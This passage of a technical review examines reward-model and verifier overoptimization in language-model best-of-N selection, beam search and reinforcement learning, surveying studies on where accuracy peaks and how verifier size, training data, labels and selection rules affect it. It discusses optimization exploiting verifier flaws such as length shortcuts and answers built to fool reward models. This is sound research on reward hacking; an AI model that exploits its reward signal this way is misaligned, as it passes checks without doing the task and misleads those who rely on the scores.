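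The experiment also departs from the theory in what a proxy can learn from a comparison. In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it. If each answer appears in just one pair, as in the experiment, every winner then has the same expected reward, about 0.56σ above the mean, and adding pairs cannot raise the achievable gain beyond that. The test prompts were also new, so none of their answers came from the training pairs. The proxies improved with M because they generalized from one answer to another, which the theory represents only loosely through p. The good fit is evidence for the shape of the curve but is little evidence that the proof explains it.

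The gold rewards were not normally distributed either. For all four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

The measurements needed to estimate the onset already exist, because the researchers searched over N for every proxy. They plot gold reward against N for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy at 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but they report no peak positions and fit no formula to them. The search also stopped at N = 8,192, so if a well-trained proxy was still improving there, its true peak is higher and later than the recorded one. Fitting a formula to the value of N at the peak, and marking the proxies that had not peaked by the end of the search, would give an estimate of the delay.

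### Volume, variety and label quality

An earlier experiment on mathematics did separate the number of labels from the variety of questions. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) built training sets from 11,000 questions in two ways. They either kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40, or kept 40 solutions per question and used as few as one eighth of the questions. Five solutions to every question and 40 solutions to an eighth of them both give about 55,000 labelled solutions, so the two approaches can be compared on the same amount of data.

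Adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question. The advantage was larger when the reward model chose among 64 candidates than among 4, as one would expect if variety in the questions removes errors among the highest-scoring solutions. But Hou and colleagues tested only these two values of N, too few to locate a peak. Their result does suggest that Aouad and colleagues would have done worse with 300,000 comparisons drawn from 100 prompts than with the same number drawn from 1,000.

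A dataset can have varied questions without covering many subjects. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Training on StackExchange data gave a score of 84.4, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, almost as high as training on the whole site, so the source of the answers and votes mattered far more than the range of topics.

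Label quality can matter more than the number of labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully selected set of comparisons. Training on 12 million more pairs from public datasets, without further checks, did not improve on it. When people and language models filtered the pairs first, performance kept rising as the set grew. In one run, about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

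These results seem to conflict with the finding that a third of the labels can change without altering the shape of the scaling curve. The kind of error probably explains the difference. Aouad and colleagues' random errors fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, and the better answer is still more likely to be preferred, so the errors tend to average out. Errors in public datasets, however, can be systematic. Liu and colleagues found that reversing the labels on pairs their filter had rejected, and adding those pairs back, improved the reward model further. For that to help, many of the original labels must have been wrong, and collecting more labels of the same kind would reinforce the error.

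Careful labelling also required guidance and tools, not just extra attention. In a smaller test, annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the starting model's average score by 0.4 points. With written guidance, search engines and other tools, they improved it by 3.2 points.

On five tasks with checkable answers, reward models trained on the filtered data kept making better selections as N increased. The exception was the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But Liu and colleagues did not compare best-of-N curves for the same model trained on different amounts of data, so their results don't show that the extra data moved the peak.

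### How more data removes an exploitable shortcut

The StackExchange experiments suggest a plausible way that more data could delay the peak. Users there usually prefer the longer answer, and Wang and colleagues' reward models learned this first. Very early in training, they correctly ranked 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those in which people preferred the shorter one. With more data, the models gradually learned when length was a poor guide: accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, while accuracy on the others stayed about the same.

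More data therefore weakened the same length shortcut that Gao and colleagues used to explain the fall in gold reward. With more data, all three models also got steadily better at spotting answers that other researchers had designed to deceive reward models, such as well-written answers to the wrong question. Wang and colleagues suggest that the known flaws of reward models may come from too little training data. However, a fixed set of deceptive answers contains only known tricks, and optimization can find others.

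When the reward models chose among 256 answers, the best amount of training data depended on the benchmark. On Alpaca Eval, where a language model judges answers by comparing them, the 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after training on 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, a similar benchmark whose instructions ask for concise answers, it kept improving until 10 million. The reward model selected shorter answers as training continued, and Alpaca Eval tends to favour longer ones. A fall in measured quality can therefore reflect the judge's bias, and a study of the onset that relied on Alpaca Eval could conclude that more data had made the reward model worse.

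### Labels collected during optimization

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues labelled all their training data before optimization began. A developer can instead stop partway, collect labels on the answers the generator now writes, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of this under two assumptions, that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances d add up across rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, adding up their gains with the reinforcement learning formula gives

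R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak then moves to

d* = k·exp(α/β − 1)

which is k times as far as with one round, so the KL divergence at the peak grows by a factor of k². In the earlier illustration with α = 1 and β = 0.40, the peak moves from 20 nats with one round to 80 with two.

Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. They expect the formula to fail once the rounds become very short, and later rounds may be harder than the first if the generator's answers become more difficult to judge. Each round also needs its own labels. But if the assumptions are even roughly right, adding labels on the answers that optimization produces would delay the peak considerably more than adding the same number on the generator's original answers.

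## Do outcome verifiers for mathematics follow the same pattern?

As an outcome verifier for mathematics selects from more candidates, accuracy can peak and then fall, as gold reward does with a reward model. It is less clear whether a larger verifier delays the peak. The clearest falls occur with small verifiers, and some larger ones show no fall even with thousands of candidates. But those larger verifiers also have different base models and training data, so size may not be the reason.

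### The peak at 400 candidates

Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter verifier on about 750,000 labelled solutions, 100 for each of the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. Accuracy peaked when the verifier chose among 400 candidates. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to find incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly, and that beyond 400 candidates this risk outweighs the benefit. If so, these solutions turn up by chance, since nobody had trained the generator to produce them.

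A voting experiment fits this explanation. Instead of returning the top-ranked solution, the system returned the most common final answer among the highest-ranked ones. Voting worked best among the top three to five solutions when there were 100 candidates, but among about the top 30 when there were 3,200, which suggests that the top-ranked solution was not reliable enough to use alone. However, a larger pool also contains more good solutions, so the experiment doesn't prove that the verifier was giving high scores to wrong solutions.

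### Size and data at a fixed N

Cobbe and colleagues used 100 candidates in almost all their other tests, because this captured most of the benefit with modest computation. Their findings on size and data therefore show how well a verifier selects at N = 100, but not the N at which its accuracy peaks.

With few training problems, using a verifier was no better than fine-tuning a model on written solutions and having it answer once. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to memorization. The verifier sees 100 solutions to each problem, so it can learn that problem's answer and grade solutions by whether they match it, which doesn't help on new problems. With more problems, it learns more general signs of correct reasoning. This need for enough problems resembles the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found for reward models, but a verifier below such a threshold has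 little useful signal to overoptimize. The generator learned from the same problems, so a smaller set affected both models.

Verifiers with 175 billion parameters needed fewer training problems than verifiers with 6 billion to outperform plain fine-tuning. However, each verifier scored solutions from a generator of its own size, and the 175-billion-parameter result comes from a single run. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the two sizes separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Differences in coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct, may explain part of that gap.

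Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the verifier often relies on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly. If so, wrong solutions with the right surface features could score highly, and a larger search would find more of them. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) later supported this suspicion. It found that removing the question from a reward model's input barely changed best-of-N accuracy, even though the model could then no longer check whether a solution answered the question.

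A small verifier can also beat much larger ones if its design gives it better information, so parameter count is a poor way to rank verifiers of different designs. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a verifier, trained on 6,000 samples per dataset, that outperformed its competitors in most best-of-N tests with less than 0.005% as many parameters. Its input is the generator's hidden states, the numbers that the generator computes internally as it writes, so the generator has already done much of the computation the verifier needs.

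Cobbe and colleagues also compared a verifier that predicted correctness after every token (a word or part of a word) with one that predicted it only at the end of the solution. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up better, and it was still improving late in training when the other had begun to overfit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, brought the end-of-solution verifier to a similar level.

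Overfitting happens during the verifier's training, whereas overoptimization can occur afterward. A verifier that memorizes less may also make fewer extreme errors, but testing this would require a curve over N for each scoring method.

### Searches of up to 8,192 candidates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran much larger searches with four reward models of different sizes. They drew about 20,000 answers to each problem from several generators and selected from random subsets of up to 8,192. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, in percent, from a single answer to the best of 8,192.

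| Test | Generator | 1.4 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Phi-3-Mini | −6 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| GSM8K | Phi-3-Small | −3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | −12 | 22 | 58 | 64 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-3B | −4 | 11 | 27 | 30 |
| MATH | Phi-3-Mini | 3 | 15 | 42 | 22 |
| MATH | Phi-3-Small | −5 | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| MATH | Mistral-7B | −20 | 47 | 133 | 102 |

On GSM8K, larger reward models did better with every generator, although the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models were close. With the smallest reward model, accuracy rose and then fell below that of a single answer. With the larger ones, accuracy always ended above its starting point. It could still have peaked earlier and partly fallen back, but Huang and colleagues report that some curves rose throughout.

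They also show how a peak can be absent. For one GSM8K problem, they plotted the scores that the 8-billion-parameter model gave to correct and incorrect answers. The highest-scoring answer was correct, so a large enough search of that pool would always return a correct answer.

The order changes on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where the 3-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion one with all three generators by about two to three times the combined standard error. The GSM8K results agree with the earlier finding that small reward models overoptimize sooner, but they can't show that size is the cause, because the four reward models also have different base models and training data. All four are general reward models, not verifiers trained on mathematical correctness.

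Huang and colleagues also analysed how far best-of-N can safely go when only the verifier's average error is known. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of its scores on the generator's ordinary answers. An answer is at most N times as likely to be the best-of-N selection as it is to be a single draw. The mean squared error among selected answers is therefore at most N·ε², and the typical error at most √N·ε. Meanwhile, the loss from not having found a good answer shrinks roughly as 1/N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two balance when

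1/N = √N·ε, or N = ε^(−2/3)

By this rule, cutting the error to one eighth justifies only four times as many candidates. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth in Yano and colleagues' formula, which assumes that scores follow bell curves. Huang and colleagues' rule allows for the worst case, in which the errors fall on the answers that a large search selects. The rule is a guarantee rather than a prediction of the peak, so results with a real verifier may keep improving with far more candidates than it justifies.

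### How the selection rule changes the peak

The peak also depends on how a system uses the scores. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter outcome verifier on 11,420 groups of solutions, each group answering one problem. They tested it on the AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, with up to 128 candidate solutions from generators of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

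Under best-of-N, accuracy soon levelled off and even fell. With many candidates it was far below majority voting, which ignores the verifier and returns the most common final answer. Montgomery and colleagues then tried weighted voting, which adds up the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Under this rule, accuracy kept improving up to 128 candidates. These are the results for the largest generator on the 2025 competition:

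| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 51.9% |
| Best-of-N, N = 32 | 60.8% |
| Majority voting, N = 32 | 66.6% |
| Weighted voting, N = 32 | 68.8% |

One overrated solution can win under best-of-N, but in a weighted vote it must outweigh all the solutions that reached the correct answer combined. Weighted voting can still fail when many wrong solutions share an answer. The same verifier can show a peak under one rule and none under the other, so an onset measured with best-of-N doesn't carry over to weighted voting.

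The size of the drop in accuracy under best-of-N is uncertain. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so getting one more wrong lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. The published margins of error, about half a point, come from resampling the same candidates, so they don't include uncertainty from the choice of problems. Montgomery and colleagues also tested only one verifier size.

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), trained verifiers with 32 billion parameters gave accuracy 4.2 points higher on average than those with 7 billion. Training data from the same domain added 10 to 11 points at either size. The size effect is tentative because only two of three planned runs of the larger verifier were completed, and the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

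In a separate test of one 7-billion-parameter configuration with weighted voting, accuracy on hard problems rose from 45.0% with two candidates to 56.5% with 16. The gain shrank with each doubling of the number of candidates, from 5.8 points to 3.6 and then 2.3, but accuracy was still rising at 16. Weighted voting may have hidden a decline that best-of-N would have shown.

### Training a verifier that writes out its checks

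Fine-tuning can improve a verifier without changing its size. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studies generative verifiers, which write out a check of a solution before giving a verdict. A solution's score is the probability of the verdict "Yes", averaged over several checks.

Singhi and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write four solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote four checks of every solution, given the reference solution. They discarded checks with the wrong verdict, balanced the "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest. The fine-tuned verifier matched the same model prompted with two examples while using up to 16 times less compute. It also reached higher accuracy overall.

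The factor of 16 refers to the total compute used to write and check solutions. Training made the verifier more useful for a given amount of compute, but the peak did not necessarily move to 16 times as many candidates. Each check by the fine-tuned model can take about twice as many tokens as a solution, so with 32 checks per solution, the total compute is about 65 times that of writing the solution alone.

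Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing budget between generating solutions and checking them. For the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. So when the best number of solutions grew tenfold, the best number of checks per solution grew about fivefold. This suggests that a larger search benefits from more accurate scores. But repeated checks only average out random errors, so they can't correct a mistake that the verifier makes every time.

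The reported accuracy does not fall in tests with up to 256 solutions per problem, but a small drop would have been hard to detect. The tests used 128 problems, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about four points. Accuracy for a smaller number of solutions, N, was estimated by averaging over all possible subsets of N sampled solutions. At N = 256 there is only one such subset, so the estimate uses a single selected solution per problem.

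### When a missing peak means little

Many evaluations test only one value of N or stop at a small one. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports results for a 72-billion-parameter outcome verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, choosing among 64 solutions. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, it reached 82.0%, compared with 84.2% for majority voting and a coverage of 96.0%. On the 2024 AIME it reached 36.7%, more than twice the 16.7% of majority voting. Results at a single value of N don't show whether the verifier's accuracy on MATH500 had already peaked at a smaller N or was never higher.

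| Study | Verifier parameters | Training data | Selection rule | Largest N | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | 6 billion | About 750,000 solutions | Best-of-N | Above 400 | At 400 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.4 billion | General reward-model data | Best-of-N | 8,192 | Yes, on GSM8K |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 to 8 billion | General reward-model data, different for each model | Best-of-N | 8,192 | None in some cases |
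| Montgomery and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 11,420 groups of solutions | Best-of-N | 128 | Levels off, then falls |
| Singhi and colleagues | 8 billion | Filtered GPT-4o checks | Best-of-N | 256 | None reported |
| *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* | 7 billion | Includes geometry problems | Weighted voting | 16 | Still rising |
| *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* | 72 billion | Not compared | Best-of-N | 64 only | Cannot be determined |

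The largest N tested limits which verifier flaws can be detected. Suppose a verifier greatly overrates one solution in 1,000. The chance of sampling at least one such solution is 2% with 16 candidates, 12% with 128, 23% with 256 and over 99.9% with 8,192. Rising accuracy up to N = 16 is therefore almost no evidence against a later peak, and even a test with 256 candidates would often miss this flaw. The curves from Huang and colleagues that never fell up to N = 8,192 are much stronger evidence, though they too could peak at a larger N.

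Averaging accuracy over N can hide a peak even when the search is large enough to find one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports accuracy on MATH500 averaged over N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. In the earlier invented example, where the verifier overrates one solution in 100, accuracy falls from 91% at N = 8 to 28% at N = 128. The average over the same five values would be 66%, the same as if accuracy had been 66% at every N.

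Liu and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by training Skywork reward models of several sizes on the same filtered data. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did not keep improving on GPQA, but this is a single exception on one benchmark, so it only weakly supports the idea that small verifiers peak sooner.

A direct test would train verifiers of several sizes on the same labelled solutions, then have each score the same several thousand candidates per problem. Repeating the test with different amounts of training data would separate the effect of data from that of size. Sampling at this scale is feasible, since Huang and colleagues have already drawn 20,000 answers per problem.

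## Do process verifiers hold up longer?

Under best-of-N, process verifiers seem to hold up longer than outcome verifiers. In a large comparison from 2023, a process verifier stayed ahead of an outcome verifier up to 1,860 candidates and avoided the decline that the outcome verifier showed on easy problems. The advantage is less reliable when a system uses the verifier after every step to discard partial solutions with low scores. Larger process verifiers are also more accurate, but the main studies of size and data report accuracy on fixed tests and don't measure when overoptimization begins.

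### From step scores to a solution score

A process verifier scores each step of a solution, so ranking whole solutions requires a rule for combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores. Other systems take the lowest score, the last score or the sum. The table applies each rule to three invented solutions.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
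| 5 steps, each scoring 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| 15 steps, each scoring 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 14.25 |
| 5 steps, the third scoring 0.20 and the rest 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 4.00 |

Multiplying the step scores penalizes longer solutions, even when none of their steps looks weaker. A large search could exploit this by finding solutions that combine several steps into one. Taking the minimum score ignores length, but one mistakenly low step score can give a correct solution a low overall score. Adding the scores favors longer solutions, so the sum is suited to comparing partial solutions with the same number of steps.

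The last-step rule works only if an early mistake lowers the scores of the steps after it, and a verifier may not learn this from its training data. In PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected, labels stop at the first wrong step. A verifier trained on it has almost no labelled examples of steps that follow a mistake, so its last-step score for a faulty solution is an extrapolation.

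Lightman and colleagues tested the product and the minimum, each with neutral steps counted as correct or as incorrect. The choice hardly mattered for their verifier, even in a large search. When it chose among 1,860 solutions, accuracy ranged from 77.4% to 78.2% across the four combinations, a difference of four problems out of 500. They did not report results for the last-step rule.

### A search of 1,860 solutions

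Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned a generator, a process verifier and an outcome verifier from GPT-4. They drew 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and measured best-of-N accuracy for each verifier. The process verifier was more accurate at every N, and its lead grew as N increased. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than majority voting.

The process verifier also did better on 234 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. With 100 candidates it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority voting.

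Lightman and colleagues mention no fall in either verifier's overall accuracy on MATH. But when they split the problems into fifths by difficulty, the outcome verifier's accuracy on the easiest fifth decreased slightly as N grew. The process verifier chose from the same solutions and showed no such decline. The outcome verifier's decline is a milder version of the fall that Cobbe and colleagues found beyond 400 candidates.

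It makes sense that the decline appeared on easy problems, where a few samples usually include a correct solution and further samples add little except wrong solutions that the verifier might overrate. On hard problems, a larger sample may contain the first correct solution, and this gain can hide the same kind of error.

Weighting votes by the process verifier's scores did not noticeably improve on returning its top-ranked solution, which further suggests that its top choices were reliable. Montgomery and colleagues found the opposite with their small outcome verifier, whose top-ranked solution was often a poor choice.

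However, the two verifiers in the 2023 comparison learned from different solutions. The outcome verifier's training set contained 100 random solutions per problem and was about ten times larger than PRM800K. The researchers collected most of PRM800K over ten rounds. In each round, they picked wrong-answer solutions that their current process verifier rated highly, had people label the steps, and retrained the verifier. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer.

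The process verifier had thus trained on the kind of solution that makes best-of-N fail, and this may explain its robustness as much as the step labels do. Adding the PRM800K solutions to a training set of random ones did not improve the outcome verifier, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the outcome verifier may have been unable to learn much from them, because a label for the whole solution does not show where a convincing argument goes wrong.

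### The same solutions with different labels

Lightman and colleagues removed the difference in training solutions in a second experiment. They trained smaller verifiers from base models that had used about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labeled the steps with the large process verifier instead of human annotators. The large verifier counted a step as wrong whenever it gave a negative label more than 20% probability.

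They then trained verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- The large verifier's judgment of each step, up to the first mistake.
- One label per solution, positive only if the large verifier accepted every step.
- One label per solution, based on the final answer.

With 500 candidates, the verifiers trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data. Whole-solution labels from the large verifier worked better than final-answer labels, probably because fewer of them were misleading.

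The large verifier supplied labels but, unlike the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment, did not judge the results. Accuracy was based on final answers, so a small verifier could not score well merely by copying the large verifier's quirks.

According to Lightman and colleagues, step labels have an advantage because they locate mistakes precisely. Most generated solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong adds little information. Step labels show where the error is and confirm that the steps before it were sound.

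The choice of which solutions to label also mattered. The researchers used a small verifier to score 1,000 solutions per problem, then built a training set mostly from the wrong solutions it rated highest. They estimate that this made step labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Retraining the small verifier between rounds of selection brought no further benefit and was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose. This is a reason to be cautious about Gao and colleagues' untested estimate of how much fresh labels help.

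The data comparison shows accuracy only at N = 500. Lightman and colleagues plotted accuracy against N only for the best verifier of each kind, trained on 200 solutions per problem. A verifier trained on 10 solutions per problem might peak sooner, but they did not test this.

### When the verifier steers the search

Best-of-N compares solutions once, after the generator has finished them, while step-level beam search compares partial solutions after every step. The generator writes K candidates for the first step, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best b. The generator then continues each of these in K/b ways, which gives K new partial solutions to score and narrow down to b again. This repeats until b complete solutions remain.

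Selecting partial solutions at each step gives the verifier's errors many more chances to determine the outcome. If the verifier gives a low score to every partial solution that could still succeed, the search discards them all and cannot recover them. Suppose this happens independently at 2% of selections. The search would then get through 10 steps without such a failure 82% of the time, but through 30 steps only 55% of the time.

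In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured the effect with generators and verifiers built on two open 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They trained their process verifiers on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset whose creators labeled each step by having a model continue the solution from that point several times and checking whether it reached the right answer. Yu, Li and Wang used final answers to train the outcome verifiers to estimate the chance that a partial solution would end correctly.

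Yu and colleagues compared coverage among b solutions from beam search with coverage among b independently sampled solutions. On GSM8K, beam search guided by a process verifier was more than 20 points ahead at b = 1, but it had fallen behind by b = 16 and was about 5 points lower at b = 32. On MATH, it was nearly 30 points lower at b = 32.

The table shows DeepSeekMath's coverage on MATH with guided search minus its coverage with plain sampling, in percentage points. The results are split by difficulty, from level 1 (easiest) to level 5.

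| Verifier | Solutions (b) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| Outcome | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process | 1 | 8.5 | 18.9 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| Process | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At b = 32, plain sampling reached higher coverage than guided search while using less computation. Guided search generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept, so plain sampling generated roughly an eighth as much text.

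The process verifiers did worse than the outcome verifiers on MATH but better on GSM8K, where the outcome verifiers' deficit was about 10 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in Math-Shepherd are partly to blame. The results are hard to compare with those of Lightman and colleagues, who used human labels, a much stronger base model and best-of-N.

Coverage under guided search kept rising with b, only more slowly, so the crossover between guided search and plain sampling is not an onset of overoptimization. In a second test, which comes closer to showing an onset, Yu and colleagues held b at 8 and increased K, so that the verifier chose the same number of partial solutions from a larger pool. Coverage did not improve and in some cases fell, but they do not state the K at which it peaked.

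In searches guided by an outcome verifier, they traced 77% to 89% of failures to selection, meaning the system had discarded every partial solution that could still succeed. To find out which partial solutions could succeed, they completed each one 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. This method misses partial solutions that succeed only rarely. They did not repeat the analysis for process verifiers.

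When Yu and colleagues chose partial solutions at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring ones, the system kept a viable solution more often on every benchmark, by up to 12 points. This suggests that always taking the highest scores was stricter than the best level of selection. They measured the improvement at individual selection steps and did not show how much it raised coverage at the end of a search.

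Lower coverage also doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Suppose plain sampling finds a correct solution to 90% of problems and guided search finds one for only 75%. If the verifier picks a correct solution for 65% of problems from the plain samples and 70% from the guided ones, guided search is still more accurate. Coverage is the right measure when something else can reliably check the finished solutions, such as a program that checks formal proofs.

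Yu and colleagues note that they varied neither verifier size nor the size of the training set. Their experiment shows that 7-billion-parameter verifiers can fail under search, but not whether larger ones would fail later. Their closest test of the effect of training data was to remove one difficulty level. When they removed level 5, the outcome verifier's deficit on level 5 problems at b = 32 grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points, and the process verifier's grew from 37.8 to 39.1. The generator was also trained without those problems, so the change does not reflect the verifier alone.

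### Larger process verifiers

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026). They trained process verifiers from seven Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and used the same generator with each. Accuracy on mathematics rose quickly with size at first and then more slowly.

We can infer little about the onset from those diminishing returns. The gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches coverage. If coverage is 90% and each larger verifier halves the gap between accuracy and coverage, accuracy might go from 70% to 80%, 85% and 87.5%. Each gain is smaller than the last, although each verifier closes the same proportion of the gap. A small gain at one value of N can also accompany a large delay in the peak, as in the earlier illustration with the best-of-N formula.

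Chen and colleagues also compared three training datasets, using 400,000 examples from each. The best dataset combined PRM800K with Math-Shepherd and kept only steps for which several language models agreed on where the error was. Best-of-N accuracy rose with N, and they report no peak. They do not say whether a small verifier's curve flattened or fell before a large one's.

Chen and colleagues got more favourable results for guided search than Yu and colleagues did. Beam search with summed step scores overtook best-of-N as the generation budget grew. The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured final-answer accuracy instead of coverage.

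Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained process verifiers that write out their reasoning about each step, then write and run Python code to check it before giving a verdict. They used only 23,000 training examples and tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. Its F1 score combines how often a verifier finds the error with how often it accepts a correct solution. The comparison verifiers in the table, from the Qwen2.5-Math series, output only scores.

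| Verifier | Parameters | Training examples | F1, one check | F1, eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | 1.5 billion | 23,000 | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM | 7 billion | 23,000 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM | 32 billion | 23,000 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | about 344,000 | 73.5 | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | about 344,000 | 78.3 | none |

The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beats the 72-billion-parameter verifier only when it averages eight checks. With one check, it scores 3.1 points lower than the larger verifier. Extra computation during checking can therefore make up for a tenfold difference in size on this benchmark, even when the smaller verifier has far fewer training examples.

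Within each design, size still helps. GenPRM gains 17.9 points from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters but only 2.4 more from 7 billion to 32 billion. The 7-billion-parameter verifier gained a similar 2.0 points when Zhao and colleagues labelled each step by how much it changed the chance of reaching the right answer, instead of by whether success was still possible.

ProcessBench cannot show when overoptimization begins, because its solutions are fixed and were not selected for high verifier scores. Zhao and colleagues did run best-of-N with up to 256 candidates on two American math competitions, the AMC and the AIME, and GenPRM's advantage over other verifiers grew with N. But their main curves only cover verifiers with up to 7 billion parameters, so they omit the 72-billion-parameter verifier that GenPRM beat on ProcessBench.

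### Fewer labels and longer checks

In Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, the contrast in training data is sharper still.

The verifier ThinkPRM writes out a check of every step. It was trained on 1,000 such checks, covering about 8,000 labelled steps. The verifier it was compared with had the same base model but gave scores directly, and was trained on 712,000 step labels, about 90 times as many.

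With best-of-N on MATH and AIME problems, ThinkPRM matched or beat the directly scoring verifier at every N tested. The directly scoring verifier's accuracy fell most clearly on 86 physics questions from GPQA, a subject outside both verifiers' training data. It dropped substantially at N = 32 and ended 8 points below ThinkPRM's. That gap is about seven questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

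This does not mean that fewer labels delay the peak. Khalifa and colleagues used the 8,000 labels to filter checks written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, keeping a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. Much of ThinkPRM's ability came from its base model's existing reasoning skill, which the directly scoring verifier used less. ThinkPRM could also use up to 8,192 tokens on each check.

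The two verifiers also judged whole solutions differently. The one that scored steps directly used the last step's score for the whole solution. It was trained on PRM800K, where labels stop at the first mistake. ThinkPRM checked the steps and then produced a separate verdict on the whole solution. The last-step rule could explain part of the drop on physics questions, but Khalifa and colleagues did not test it separately.

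Khalifa and colleagues found that, with the design fixed, ThinkPRM verifiers trained on 65,000 checks selected better solutions on MATH than those trained on 1,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier also performed better when trained on 65,000 checks with correct verdicts on every step than when trained on 128,000 checks filtered only by their verdict on the whole solution. The researchers measured how well the verifiers selected solutions, but did not report where accuracy peaked for each amount of data.

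Larger verifiers were not consistently more accurate in experiments by Khalifa and colleagues. On olympiad problems from ProcessBench, F1 scores for judging whether a solution contained a mistake were 76.3 at 1.5 billion parameters, 73.4 at 7 billion, 87.3 at 14 billion and 73.1 at 32 billion. The largest model failed to give a usable verdict in 15% of cases, and they suspect that training all of its parameters, instead of a small added set, would have fixed this. A larger verifier can therefore do worse because its training was less effective.

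Verifiers that write out their checks also tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1. If hundreds of candidates score almost exactly 1, small and possibly meaningless differences determine which one is selected. Accuracy could then level off as N grows, because a larger pool mostly adds candidates with nearly the same top score. Averaging several checks spreads the scores out and makes the ranking finer.

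## What happens when a model is trained against the verifier?

A generator trained against a larger verifier usually takes longer to exploit it. The best evidence comes from one set of experiments on grade-school mathematics, in which the smallest and largest verifiers did not follow this trend. Retraining a verifier on wrong solutions that earlier versions had accepted also delayed overoptimization, even though the amount of training data stayed the same.

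### Why training finds what sampling misses

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the generator after every batch, so small advantages in score accumulate.

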